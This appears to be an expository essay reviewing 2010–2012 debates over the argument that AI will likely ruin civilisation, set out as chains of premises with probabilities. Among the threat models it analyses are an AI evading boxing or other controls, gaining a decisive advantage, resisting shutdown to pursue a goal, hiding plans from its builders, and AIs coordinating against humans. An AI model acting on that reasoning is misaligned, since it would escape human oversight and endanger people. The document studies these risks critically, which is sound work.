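Some readers in *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a LessWrong thread about the essay, were puzzled by the complaint. One said Goertzel's version matched what they had been reading on the site. But when others asked for a single document setting out the argument, they received a collection of links.

Another reader thought Goertzel had misdescribed the worry about values. To this reader, the main danger was that programmers would fail to give an AI roughly human values in the first place, not that those values would later drift. Goertzel's evidence that human values are robust has little bearing on that difficulty. He had himself called human values nebulous and ever-shifting when arguing that nobody could formalise them.

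Much of the thread concerned Yudkowsky's description of disaster as "the default case". One reader complained that the phrase was too vague to criticise. Another took it to mean what will probably happen unless people take specific steps to prevent it, just as someone who knocks down a beehive will probably get stung. Untested software nearly always has bugs, so an untested AI would probably have some in the parts meant to keep it from killing people. A critic replied that this was a reason to test it. Defenders of the institute answered that testing a program capable of a hard takeoff might start one. Goertzel's plan to experiment with artificial toddlers is therefore safe only if systems at that level can't take off.

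Robin Hanson's reply, *Goertzel on Friendly AI* (2010), rejected part of the argument but reached a similar conclusion. Hanson was sceptical that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. But he thought it likely that economic growth would speed up greatly and suddenly and that most future intelligence would be artificial. He also thought uncontrolled competition would inevitably produce creatures with values different from ours and behaviour we would dislike. In that sense he thought a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI was likely, though he found it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants to have different values.

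In *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), the critic Alexander Kruel asked the institute to state its premises, its probability distributions and the calculation that had led it to make Friendly AI its top priority. He explained in the comments that he wanted formulas into which people could put their own guesses, not figures that would survive academic review. One reader replied that any figures would be order-of-magnitude estimates, and that publishing them would give hostile readers something to attack.

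Goertzel supported the request but predicted that a formal version would give a very broad result, showing that nobody could confidently say that AI without a provably Friendly design would almost certainly be disastrous, or that it almost certainly wouldn't be. Nielsen's range of 0.2% to just over 70%, published two months later for a different outcome, was about as broad. In the same thread, Goertzel said he strongly suspected that a hard takeoff was extremely likely once an AI was as capable as a smart computer scientist, unless its makers gave it goals that worked against one. He admitted he had no compelling argument for this. He and the institute therefore disagreed less about whether a takeoff would happen than about how early it could start and how it would end.

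Goertzel had named the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who did not accept the Scary Idea. A commenter recalled, second-hand, that Bostrom put the chance of AI by 2100 near 50% and the existential risk, if it arrived, near 20%, which multiply to a 10% chance of catastrophe. These figures don't show what Bostrom thought of the Scary Idea, because the 20% includes futures in which the builders solve the safety problem. If they had a 75% chance of solving it completely, a 20% overall risk would imply an 80% risk if they failed.

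The institute's director eventually agreed with the complaint. Muehlhauser and Goertzel returned to the essay in a written exchange, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Goertzel recalled that Salamon had told his students at Rutgers University in 2010 that a superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He objected that nobody planned to build a random mind. His own plan was to give an AI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human design, and to raise it with care. By his account, she then said only that the risk was not zero and that people should be careful.

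Goertzel said he had gone through much the same conversation with several other people from the institute. Michael Anissimov, a long-time staff member, had promised him a rigorous argument after the 2010 essay but not produced it. Muehlhauser replied that he had "the same complaint". He said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He planned to write one for whatever he still believed after working through it.

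Kaj Sotala, who did paid work for the institute, tried to answer the point about careful upbringing in a draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012). Sotala argued that human concepts are too complicated for anyone to define fully, so an AI would probably learn slightly different ones, and acting on them could be catastrophic. Sotala also argued that people couldn't check for the differences because the AI's concepts would be hard to read. One reader objected that a superintelligent AI should be able to work out what its makers had meant. Sotala replied that an AI does not consult its programming and interpret it, just as people don't stop feeling hungry when they learn why hunger evolved.

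The draft concluded that there was a "very large chance" of unfriendliness but gave no number. Its starting premise was that people would at some point lose control of the AI, so it did not estimate the chance of keeping control. A reader with a background in theoretical computer science felt that the draft put numbers on informal paragraphs to make them seem formal.

### utilitymonster's ten lines

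The most complete list came from a LessWrong user. In 2012 utilitymonster, in *What is the best compact formalization of the argument for AI risk*, set out one version of the Scary Idea in ten lines and asked readers which premises seemed weakest. Slightly reworded, the lines are:

| Line | Claim | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At some point, the most powerful AI will go very quickly from a harmless level to superintelligence | Premise |
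| 2 | This AI will maximise a goal function | Premise |
| 3 | Given 1 and 2, it will have a decisive advantage unless people use adequate controls | Premise |
| 4 | People will not use adequate controls | Premise |
| 5 | The AI will have a decisive advantage | Follows from 1 to 4 |
| 6 | If it has one, civilisation will be ruined unless its designers gave it goals that stably align with ours | Premise |
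| 7 | Its goals will not stably align with ours unless the first team to build it prepares adequately | Premise |
| 8 | Civilisation will be ruined shortly after the takeoff unless that team prepares adequately | Follows from 5 to 7 |
| 9 | That team will not prepare adequately | Premise |
| 10 | Civilisation will be ruined shortly after the takeoff | Follows from 8 and 9 |

A goal function is a rule that scores possible outcomes, and an AI that maximises one chooses whatever it expects to score highest. A decisive advantage, which utilitymonster doesn't define, presumably means enough power that nobody can stop the AI.

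The argument has seven premises and three conclusions. The conclusions add no uncertainty of their own, so a forecaster needs only seven probabilities, and utilitymonster gave none of them. The first premise assumes that somebody builds the AI, that it becomes superintelligent and that this happens quickly. It sets no date, so its probability is the chance that this ever happens, rather than the chance that it happens this century.

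Line 4 covers the stage in which nobody corrects the mistake. As an example of a control, utilitymonster gives "boxing", or keeping the AI in a sealed system. The usual chain puts unfriendly goals before the failure to correct them, but here the controls come first because they have to work before the AI gains its advantage. After that it is too late to correct the mistake, since according to line 6 an AI with a decisive advantage and the wrong goals will ruin civilisation. The preparation in line 9 happens before the takeoff and is meant to get the goals right so that nobody has to correct them.

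Salamon's 40% chance of managing safeguards had covered both kinds of precaution. Separating them into two premises lets a reader dispute line 4 if they trust an off switch, or line 9 if they trust the designers. The premises are still related, because a team that neglects controls has probably neglected the AI's goals too.

The word "adequate" can cause double counting. If it means "good enough to succeed", lines 3 and 7 are almost true by definition, and nearly all the doubt belongs in lines 4 and 9. A forecaster who lowers the probability of all four premises for the same reason will get too low an estimate. The argument also has a small gap, since no premise establishes that ruin will come "shortly" after the takeoff. Adding "soon" to line 6 would fix this.

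### Shorter versions and weak premises

One reader replaced the two premises about preparation with a single claim that the AI's designers will not give it goals that "stably and extremely closely" align with human ones. This leaves six premises and avoids the vagueness of "adequate preparations". Requiring the goals to align "extremely closely" sets a standard that the designers are more likely to miss, but missing it is less likely to ruin civilisation.

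Another reader started from Chalmers's conclusion and used only three premises: there will be superintelligence, civilisation will be ruined if its goals differ significantly from ours, and its goals will differ significantly without a massive effort. This version covers slow takeoffs as well as fast ones, but it has no separate premise about controls, so anyone who expects people to contain a badly designed AI has to dispute the premise about ruin. Its conclusion is also only that civilisation will be ruined without a massive effort, so a forecaster would still have to estimate the chance that people make that effort and that it works. The reader acknowledged that this version packed more argument into each premise.

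Readers disagreed about which premises were weakest. One was least confident in the premises about the fast takeoff, the goal function and the failure of controls (lines 1, 2 and 4). Another thought the premise about the goal function was very likely and asked for a reason to doubt it. A third asked where the premise about ruin came from. A software developer was most confident about the failures of control and preparation (lines 4 and 9), comparing them to the first flight of a new autopilot with its programmers on board.

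The same developer also thought a self-improving AI might find a way to feed itself reward and lose interest in everything else, which would prevent a takeoff. The developer added that an AI might be friendly enough without being perfectly friendly, as governments are when they tax people but otherwise let them live normal lives, and that humans "would be cheap to store". Another commenter thought a united society could slow progress as much as it liked. Kruel replied to utilitymonster in a separate post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012).

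### How a valid argument becomes a probability

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The conclusion is therefore at least as probable as all the premises being true together:

P(conclusion) ≥ P(all premises true)

The chain rule gives the right-hand side as a product of conditional probabilities. This product is only a lower bound because the conclusion might be true even if a premise is false:

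P(conclusion) = P(all premises true) + P(some premise false) × P(conclusion | some premise false)

Here is a made-up example using utilitymonster's premises. They are easier to estimate in a different order, with each "unless" after the condition it depends on. Each figure assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (1) | 50% | 50% |
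| AI maximises a goal function (2) | 80% | 40% |
| No adequate controls (4) | 75% | 30% |
| Decisive advantage (3) | 80% | 24% |
| No adequate preparation (9) | 75% | 18% |
| Goals do not align (7) | 90% | 16.2% |
| Civilisation ruined (6) | 90% | 14.6% |

The chance of ruin shortly after a fast takeoff is therefore at least 14.6%. There is also a 35.4% chance that a fast takeoff happens but some other premise is false. Ruin could still follow, for example if the AI has a jumble of drives instead of a goal function, or if its owners misuse an AI that does exactly what they ask. If one in ten of these cases ends in ruin, the total rises to 18.1%.

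The remaining 50% of cases have no fast takeoff, so they can't make utilitymonster's conclusion true as worded, but they do affect the overall chance that AI ruins civilisation. Hanson's economy of competing machines could be one of these cases if no single AI leaps ahead of the rest. If one in ten of these cases also ends in ruin, the total chance is 23.1%.

If a critic proved that there will be no fast takeoff, the product of the probabilities would be zero. That would defeat this argument, but the chance of catastrophe by other routes would still be unknown.

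The bound holds only if each premise's probability is conditional on the premises before it, and a reader of utilitymonster's post warned that people often assume independence without justification. If two premises each have a 50% chance of being true but cannot both be true, multiplying their probabilities gives 25%, although the chance that both are true is zero.

A forecaster who has only a separate probability for each premise can get a lower bound for the conclusion by adding up the probabilities that each premise is false and subtracting the total from 100%. With seven premises at 95% each, the total is 35%, so the conclusion is at least 65% likely however the premises are related. Treating them as independent gives about 70%. At 85% each, the total is 105%, and the method no longer gives a lower bound above zero.

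## Alexander Kruel's case that the argument needs too many premises (2012)

Alexander Kruel answered utilitymonster's list with his own, written for the opposite purpose. Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, had asked the institute in 2010 to publish its premises and probabilities. In March 2012, still without them, he wrote *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, which lists nine premises that he thought all had to be true before a donation to the institute made sense. It is the fullest attempt from these years to use a chain of premises against the institute. Kruel wrote it quickly, called it informal, and gave no probability for any of the premises.

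### Five premises for a takeoff

The first five premises concern whether an AI will improve itself explosively.

| Premise | Kruel's main reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| P1. Fast, dangerous self-improvement is logically possible | Even the best possible algorithms may gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power |
| P2. It is physically possible | Theories of general intelligence such as AIXI are too abstract to show what a real machine could do |
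| P3. It is economically feasible | Physics allows antimatter bombs, but producing the half gram for one Hiroshima-sized explosion would take 2 billion years |
| P4. It is the default outcome of creating human-level AI | Developers clever enough to build such a machine would have to forget to limit the time, space and energy it uses |
| P5. People will develop human-level AI quickly | Nobody has evidence of a principle that would let people grow a superhuman intelligence overnight |

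Kruel combined them in a formula, in which ∧ means "and":

P(FOOM) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5)

He added that many more premises had to be true, for example that an AI at each level of intelligence can cope with its own complexity, but he thought the five above were enough to show that the case for a hard takeoff was "strongly conjunctive". He had already argued this in 2011.

Kruel's chain ends at the takeoff, so P(FOOM) is the probability of a takeoff, not of a catastrophe. He discusses unfriendly goals and people failing to correct them, but doesn't make either a separate premise.

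### Nested and unnecessary premises

Readers soon noticed that P3 implies P2 and that P2 implies P1. Anything economically feasible must be physically possible, and anything physically possible must be logically possible. The first three premises together are therefore equivalent to P3 alone.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the five premises an 80% chance and multiplies them as if they were independent, getting 33%. But if P3 contains P1 and P2, its 80% already allows for the chance that either is false. The forecaster should then multiply only the chances for P3, P4 and P5, which gives 51%.

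The 33% would be correct if each 80% were conditional on the premises before it. But then the chance that P3 is true would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A forecaster who believes explosive self-improvement has an 80% chance of being feasible can't also accept 51%.

Kruel first replied that P2 does not imply P3, so P2 still has to be true. The LessWrong writer gwern answered that listing a premise already implied by another is an effective way to bias the result, because people count the same doubt twice. Splitting premises can also bias the result, as it did with Nielsen's stages. If a forecaster never gives any premise more than 99%, the joint probability of two premises can reach 98%, but that of six can reach only 94%. Kruel accepted the point about double counting. He wrote "I am simply wrong" as far as his post suggested counting twice, and explained that he had only wanted to show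 that an AI catastrophe is less likely than its logical or physical possibility.

Another reader called the formula wrong because the premises aren't independent, and proposed replacing it with P(P1) × P(P2|P1) and so on. By the chain rule, the two expressions are equal. Kruel had written down the probability that all five premises are true and never multiplied anything, so neither dependence between the premises nor their nesting makes his formula false. They cause problems only when someone fills in the numbers.

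The objection that some premises are unnecessary is stronger, because it applies to the formula itself. A takeoff could occur without being the default outcome of creating AI, so P4 is unnecessary. The reader who pointed this out also rejected P5, because a takeoff could happen a thousand years from now. That reader took "quickly" to mean "soon", whereas Kruel was mainly asking whether progress would be sudden or gradual. But P5 is unnecessary in Kruel's sense too, because people could approach human-level AI gradually over several decades and the resulting machine could then improve itself very fast.

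For a hard takeoff in the broader sense, even P3 may be unnecessary. A reader noted that Yudkowsky had described other routes to one. For example, if computers are plentiful when somebody builds the first AI, it could spread onto the spare hardware and become a society of cooperating AIs without redesigning itself. Kruel promised to review these scenarios, but suspected that people with good software tools could do most of what such machines could.

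gwern concluded that Kruel's conjunction gives a lower bound "at best". It would be a lower bound if the five premises together guaranteed a takeoff, but Kruel himself believed that a takeoff required more than these five. His formula therefore leaves out some real requirements, which makes the result too high, and includes some unnecessary ones, which makes it too low.

In the made-up example, P3, P4 and P5 were all true 51% of the time, which is the figure the formula gives. Suppose the missing requirements are met in three quarters of those cases, which gives 38%. P3 is true but P4 or P5 is false another 29% of the time, and if a quarter of those cases lead to a takeoff anyway, they add 7%, for a total of about 46%. If the missing requirements are met 95% of the time instead, the total is 56%, so the formula's 51% is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

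### Whether the doubts survive

Kruel's reasons for doubting the premises still apply after the premises are merged. Someone who suspects that intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns should still lower the probability of P3, but only once.

Kruel compared a clever AI to a hundred leading scientists and military strategists sent back in time to destroy the Roman empire. He argued that even with a machine gun each, they would run out of ammunition, and they couldn't make more because modern weapons depend on a whole industrial civilisation. He thought the AI would similarly have plenty of knowledge but no means of using it.

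One reader replied, "Imagine a group of 530 Spaniards", referring to the conquest of the Aztecs. Kruel objected that the Spaniards had local allies and that other peoples in the region held out for more than a century. The reader asked whether a future history book would also reassure him if it said that AI needed 170 years to eliminate the last humans hiding beneath the surface of Ganymede, but admitted that the remark about the Spaniards had been unfair. gwern made the more serious objection that an AI would not be stranded in a primitive society, since the industrial civilisation it needed would already exist.

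That removes most of the analogy's force, but not all. Another reader defended Kruel by arguing that a superintelligence might do the equivalent of centuries of thinking in a short time, but its plans would still depend on factories and people working at their usual speed. This is a good reason to doubt that a takeover would happen overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt that one would happen at all. Kruel conceded that an AI with advanced nanotechnology, which could build things without human factories, could take over the world.

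Kruel also argued that major discoveries come from many people with different aims exploring ideas that look useless at the time. He thought an AI with one simple goal would lack the creativity to do this. gwern pointed out that even simple chess and Go programs find fascinating moves, and that a very intelligent machine should be able to notice that it was doing too little research and do more. This seems right, because an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips still has a reason to explore widely if exploring leads to more paperclips.

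Kruel made a better argument about whether an AI could hide its plans. Before improving itself, an AI has to predict what the improved version will do, or it risks changing its own goals. If it has a method for this, Kruel asked, why couldn't its builders use the same method to predict the AI? Without one, how could it improve itself safely?

gwern replied that programmers can't predict the next move of their own chess programs, and that there is even a contest for writing malicious code that looks innocent. Kruel answered that he meant only that people could use the same technique as the AI, and that taking over the world would involve a huge number of actions, not just hidden code. gwern agreed that people would notice those actions, but thought this might be too late to help. One reader expected developers to make a complicated AI easy to inspect. Another, apparently familiar with large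 software projects, expected them to write parts of it in a caffeine-fuelled rush two days before the deadline.

Kruel's dilemma shows that a method for predicting the AI might exist, but not that its builders would understand it, have time to use it, or choose to. It therefore supports giving some probability to people catching the problem in time, which belongs in the last of the usual four stages. Kruel placed it under P3, economic feasibility, so a forecaster could easily count it twice.

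Under P4, Kruel argued that an AI would not protect itself unless somebody programmed it to. He said it could maximise paperclips without regard to whether anyone switched it off, or even wait for paperclips to form by chance. This conflicts with Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. They are right if the goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, since a machine that is switched off makes fewer. But an AI whose goal was to make a hundred paperclips by Friday, using one factory, would have much less reason to resist being switched off. The strength of Kruel's objection therefore depends on what goals developers choose.

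### What readers made of it

One reader called Kruel's post a "fantastic post" that set a new standard for scepticism about the institute, and hoped others would try to rebut it in as much detail. Another complained that Kruel had listed every thought that came into his head.

Another reader told Kruel to start with Yudkowsky's long series of posts on rationality, because they had changed the reader's own mind about AI. When Kruel asked which ones, the reader went through the list and was surprised to find none that seemed to make the case directly. Goertzel had run into the same difficulty two years earlier.

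This reader put the chance that unfriendly AI would seriously damage or destroy civilisation within a few centuries at "maybe 50%" if nobody did much to prevent it. Kruel objected that people were choosing 50% because they had no evidence either way, and then using the enormous stakes to demand action. He gave no figure of his own, but he did not consider the risk negligible. He wrote that if he controlled the world's resources, he would give the institute a share, though he would not choose it if he could support only one cause.

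### Four premises for a donation

The other four premises are about the institute. Kruel assumed here that the first five were true.

| Premise | Kruel's main reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| P6. The institute can solve the problem of friendly AI | It may be so hard that money does more good against a smaller but easier risk |
| P7. Its work does not increase the risks from AI | It may solve problems that make AI easier to build, and fail to keep the answers secret |
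| P8. Its work does not lead to something worse than extinction | An almost friendly AI might create "a living hell", or the staff might build one that serves themselves |
| P9. It makes sense to support the institute now | Later researchers with better tools may make today's work obsolete |

P(CHARITY) = P(P6 ∧ P7 ∧ P8 ∧ P9)

Since this takes the takeoff for granted, it is really a conditional probability.

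The replies weaken this chain more than they did the first one. P6 is unnecessary because the institute could succeed without solving friendly AI, for example by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous machine. P7 and P8 are too strict. Work that increased one danger slightly and reduced another greatly would still be worth funding, so the two premises should be a single question about whether the good outweighs the harm. A reader also objected that P9 is the conclusion of the argument, in which case the other three premises add nothing. That objection is fair to Kruel's wording, but a footnote shows that he meant the narrower question of timing.

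A deeper difficulty is that the value of a donation is a matter of degree, which a list of true-or-false premises cannot measure. In his example under P6, Kruel supposed that AI has a 60% chance of wiping out humanity and some other danger has a 10% chance. If the problem of friendly AI is at most a sixth as likely to be solved as the other problem, working on it does no more good. This comparison is sensible, but it depends on the ratio between the two chances of success and does not establish whether P6 is true.

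One reader proposed a tenth premise, that no other charity would do more good with the money. Kruel called that problem "incredibly mathy" and was happy to leave it to Holden Karnofsky.

### Karnofsky's doubts about relevance

The footnote to P9 quotes *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), a record of a call and about six weeks of emails between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky argued that if knowledge will be useful only in the distant future, somebody will probably have a far more efficient tool for producing it by then. He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet.

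Tallinn accepted that this could happen, but he put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He estimated this directly, without giving a figure for each stage. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where even an ill-timed search for a cure is better than doing nothing.

Karnofsky also imagined an AI that worked like Google Maps, calculating and displaying the best plan but leaving people to carry it out. He later called this a "tool", in contrast to an "agent" that acts by itself. Tallinn replied that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a simple program that carried out its plans. Karnofsky also said that to believe the institute's work would matter, a donor had to assume both that a hard takeoff would happen and that it would come from a computer rewriting its own code.

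Karnofsky called such a tool enormously dangerous, because a greedy owner could use it to develop superweapons and take over the world, but he expected research on friendly goals to make little difference to that danger. He and Tallinn therefore disagreed less about whether advanced AI was dangerous than about whether the institute was preparing for the right danger. A donor might reasonably give P(CHARITY) a very low value for Karnofsky's reasons and still expect a catastrophe.

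Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. His main suspicion was that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI wouldn't apply to what happened. This is hard to express as a probability for one of the stages, because it is a doubt about whether the stages are the right ones.

In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky quantified that doubt, putting the probability that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at over 90%. He called the institute's scenario "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears", but he didn't get the figure by multiplying probabilities. Among other things, the scenario requires a sudden jump to general AI, before narrower programs have changed the world or made the research obsolete. It also requires that making an AI friendly is a separate task from making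 it intelligent. Karnofsky doubted this because, as far as he knew, the programmers of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give.

Karnofsky also listed some more familiar doubts, including whether AI would come soon and whether it would be as powerful as the institute expected. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if those had been the only objections. Both critics thought the case needed too many premises, but much of Kruel's argument under P1 to P3 is about how powerful an AI could become, which Karnofsky did not consider a decisive objection.

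### "Too many ANDs"

Near the end of their emails, Tallinn used the same kind of argument against Karnofsky. As Tallinn understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99% confident that, barring other disasters, the first general AI would be a tool, AND that it would have no harmful side effects, AND that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. Tallinn put the probability of all three being true at less than 10% because of "too many ANDs" alone, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence.

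For three conditions to have a 99% chance of all being true, each needs a conditional probability of about 99.7% on average. Tallinn was right that this is a lot to ask. But for the combined chance to fall below 10%, the average must be below about 46%, and the number of conditions alone can't justify an average that low. The conditions also make one another more likely. Developers careful enough to build a tool are probably less likely than others to turn it into something else.

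Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position. He thought it more likely that narrower AI would make the institute's work obsolete first, or that the whole discussion would look silly in fifty years. He also doubted that counting conditions could settle anything, since "any prediction can be rephrased" as a product of any number of conditions. He thought the institute's work would be useful only if a long series of questionable assumptions held, and he could see that Tallinn thought the same about the tool.

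## Many requirements or many routes: the dispute over conjunction and disjunction

Karnofsky and Tallinn each suspected that the other's argument required too many things to be true at once. The institute's critics and defenders had the same disagreement about AI catastrophe as a whole.

The critics saw catastrophe as a conjunction of four events. Somebody has to build human-level AI, the AI has to improve itself explosively, its goals have to be wrong, and every attempt to stop it has to fail. Nobody has seen any of this happen. A well-told story makes it easy to forget how many events it requires. Even if each event has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four is 41%, which is less than even.

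The defenders saw catastrophe as a disjunction. AI might become dangerous through better software, through more hardware, or by gradually taking over work that people used to do. It might escape from its owners, or they might release it. Refuting one of these routes doesn't rule out the others, so a forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of the stages in a single route has estimated the probability of that route alone.

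Each side is right about the arithmetic of its own model, but it is hard to decide which model fits AI. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a disaster that needs several conditions can't be more likely than any one of them, and a disaster that any of several conditions can cause can't be less likely than any one of them.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

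In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether AI would take off suddenly. MIRI later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over anything. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. He asked why a small team of AI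 minds should do any better. Yudkowsky thought the answer depended largely on how quickly a project's output feeds back into its own progress.

On 9 December, Yudkowsky made the case for many routes in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He recommended imagining several ways the future could go, but noted that this makes a theory look complicated and its author look unsure. He quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes on lawyers, who avoid telling a jury that the defendant killed either for money, or for love, or for revenge, because a list of possible motives is less persuasive than a single motive, even though it is more probable.

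Yudkowsky then gave three reasons to expect a hard takeoff, each short enough to print on a T-shirt:

- Computing power per dollar already doubles every eighteen months, so what happens when computers do the research?
- Human brains are very like chimpanzee brains but far more powerful, so small improvements at around our level must bring large gains.
- Human brains are only four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and an AI could suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware.

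He called these "to some extent disjunctive", because any one of them might be enough for a takeoff. All three are routes to the second of the usual four stages. The post doesn't argue that there are also many routes to unfriendly goals, or many ways of failing to correct them.

The three reasons are also less separate than they look. If extra intelligence soon stops being much use, faster research and more hardware will both achieve little. One commenter noted that bottlenose dolphins have twice the brain volume of other dolphins without being massively more powerful. Another complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing that a takeoff was possible and then wrote as if he had shown it was inevitable.

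The post's other idea was the "antiprediction", a forecast that sounds daring but rules out only a small part of what could happen, such as "You won't win the lottery." Yudkowsky argued that a takeoff lasting between a week and a century was a narrow target, because it would have to take between about 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ consecutive steps on a 2 GHz processor. He concluded that a takeoff would probably last less than a week or more than a century, and that in the slow case a faster AI would overtake it. If this is right, a very fast takeoff is hardly an extra requirement.

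He admitted that this was a naive version of the argument. Its weakness is the choice of scale, since nobody has a list of the possible takeoff speeds as they would of the tickets in a lottery. He mentioned a logarithmic scale running from the Planck time, a tiny fraction of a second, to the age of the universe. The interval from a week to a century takes up about 6% of that scale, but more than half of a logarithmic scale from an hour to a thousand years.

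Hanson replied the next day in a post called "What Core Argument?". He wrote that people kept asking him to return to the core of Yudkowsky's argument, but "there's just not much there". As he understood it, one AI would grow within about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this meant growth of over twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings. (Sixty doublings are actually about eighteen orders of magnitude.) Sixty doublings in a week is one every 2.8 hours. He wrote that few AI researchers or growth economists would expect anything like it. Usually dozens of factors grow together and speed one another up, yet the total still grows at a steady percentage rate, with rare jumps to a faster one.

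Yudkowsky answered that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected the AI to take some years to reach the critical point. A day later he added that his argument would also work with a takeoff lasting two years. If the total growth is still sixty doublings, each would then take about twelve days. Hanson had guessed in a comment that a whole economy run on machine intelligence would double every week to month, a range that includes twelve days. But he found it incredible that one small project could grow that fast and leave everyone else behind.

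Hanson thought that a single stage demanded too much. His post therefore isn't an example of the argument from too many requirements, which lists the things that have to be true and multiplies their probabilities. If he was right about growth, Yudkowsky's three reasons would tend to fail together, and having three of them would help much less than it seems to.

In a 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, Hanson called a sudden takeover by one AI "a small chance" that was worth protecting against. Yudkowsky also saw a second route to catastrophe that didn't depend on a single AI. He feared that a population of AIs would easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal system. Hanson thought that property rights, at least limited ones, would probably survive because they keep the peace among the AIs. Someone who agreed with Hanson that a takeover by one AI was unlikely would still have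 to decide who was right about this second route.

The comments on Yudkowsky's post also led to a bet. A reader predicted that somebody would build a superintelligence without considering Friendliness at all and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if this happened, and the reader posted the money. Yudkowsky could have offered these odds while thinking disaster quite unlikely, rather than 99% certain, because he also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds a superintelligence or if its designers are careful.

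### The psychology of "and" and "or"

Each side can find support in the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a 1983 paper they described Linda, a single, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of one group of students committed the conjunction fallacy by choosing the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

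Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two countries to break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the invasion was an additional requirement. The invasion also supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe. Critics of the institute could reasonably suspect that the details in an account of an AI's escape make it easier to believe in the same way.

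The defenders' evidence is in a 1974 paper in which Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel. People chose which of two events to bet on. The events involved drawing marbles from a bag and putting each one back before the next draw.

| To win, draw | Share of red marbles in the bag | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A red marble in one draw | 50% | 50% |
| A red marble in all seven draws | 90% | 48% |
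| A red marble in at least one of seven draws | 10% | 52% |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, choosing the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the chance of red on each of the seven draws, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough. They concluded that people overestimate the chance that plans will succeed when many steps must go right, and underestimate the risk of failure in complicated systems such as nuclear reactors, in which any one of many parts can fail.

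The true chances in these bets differ by only two percentage points, so the preferences show the direction of the error but not its size. The preferences also involve one mistake rather than two opposite ones. With the mostly white bag, the bettor loses only by drawing seven white marbles in a row, which has the same 48% chance as drawing seven reds in a row from the mostly red bag. Anyone who overestimates the chance of a long run of likely events will therefore underestimate the chance that something interrupts it.

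That makes the research hard to use in the dispute about AI. People will tend to overrate the probability of whichever outcome needs a long run of events. That could be catastrophe, or it could be safety, if safety needs every laboratory to be careful every year. A forecaster can't learn from psychology which case applies to AI. Yudkowsky almost certainly knew about such biases, since he wrote *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) for the same book as his chapter on AI.

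Muehlhauser and Salamon relied on the 1974 paper in drafting their chapter on the intelligence explosion. In an early draft, they wrote that the explosion might have a fair probability because, "like the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets", it could come about in many ways, and that people underrate such "disjunctive" events. In Muehlhauser's *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, the same passage called them "convergent outcomes". Muehlhauser also promised there not to tell detailed stories about the future, or to assume that Moore's law would continue or that progress would speed up. This is a sensible defence against the conjunction fallacy, since a claim with fewer details has fewer ways to be false.

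The comparison with eyes is less helpful. Biologists know that eyes can evolve by many paths because they have found many kinds of eye. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so its many paths are still hypothetical. The many paths to an eye also share a requirement, since no eye is much use without light.

### Kruel's question and the reply to it

Kruel discussed the early draft in November 2011, four months before he published his own list of premises. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (Kruel, 2011) argues that the many routes all share hidden requirements.

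Kruel's example was a prediction that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. It sounds disjunctive because she will go if she is hungry, is thirsty or needs a new coffee machine. But she also has to have money, and the shop has to be open. Kruel added that he didn't know whether Mary was a human or a dog.

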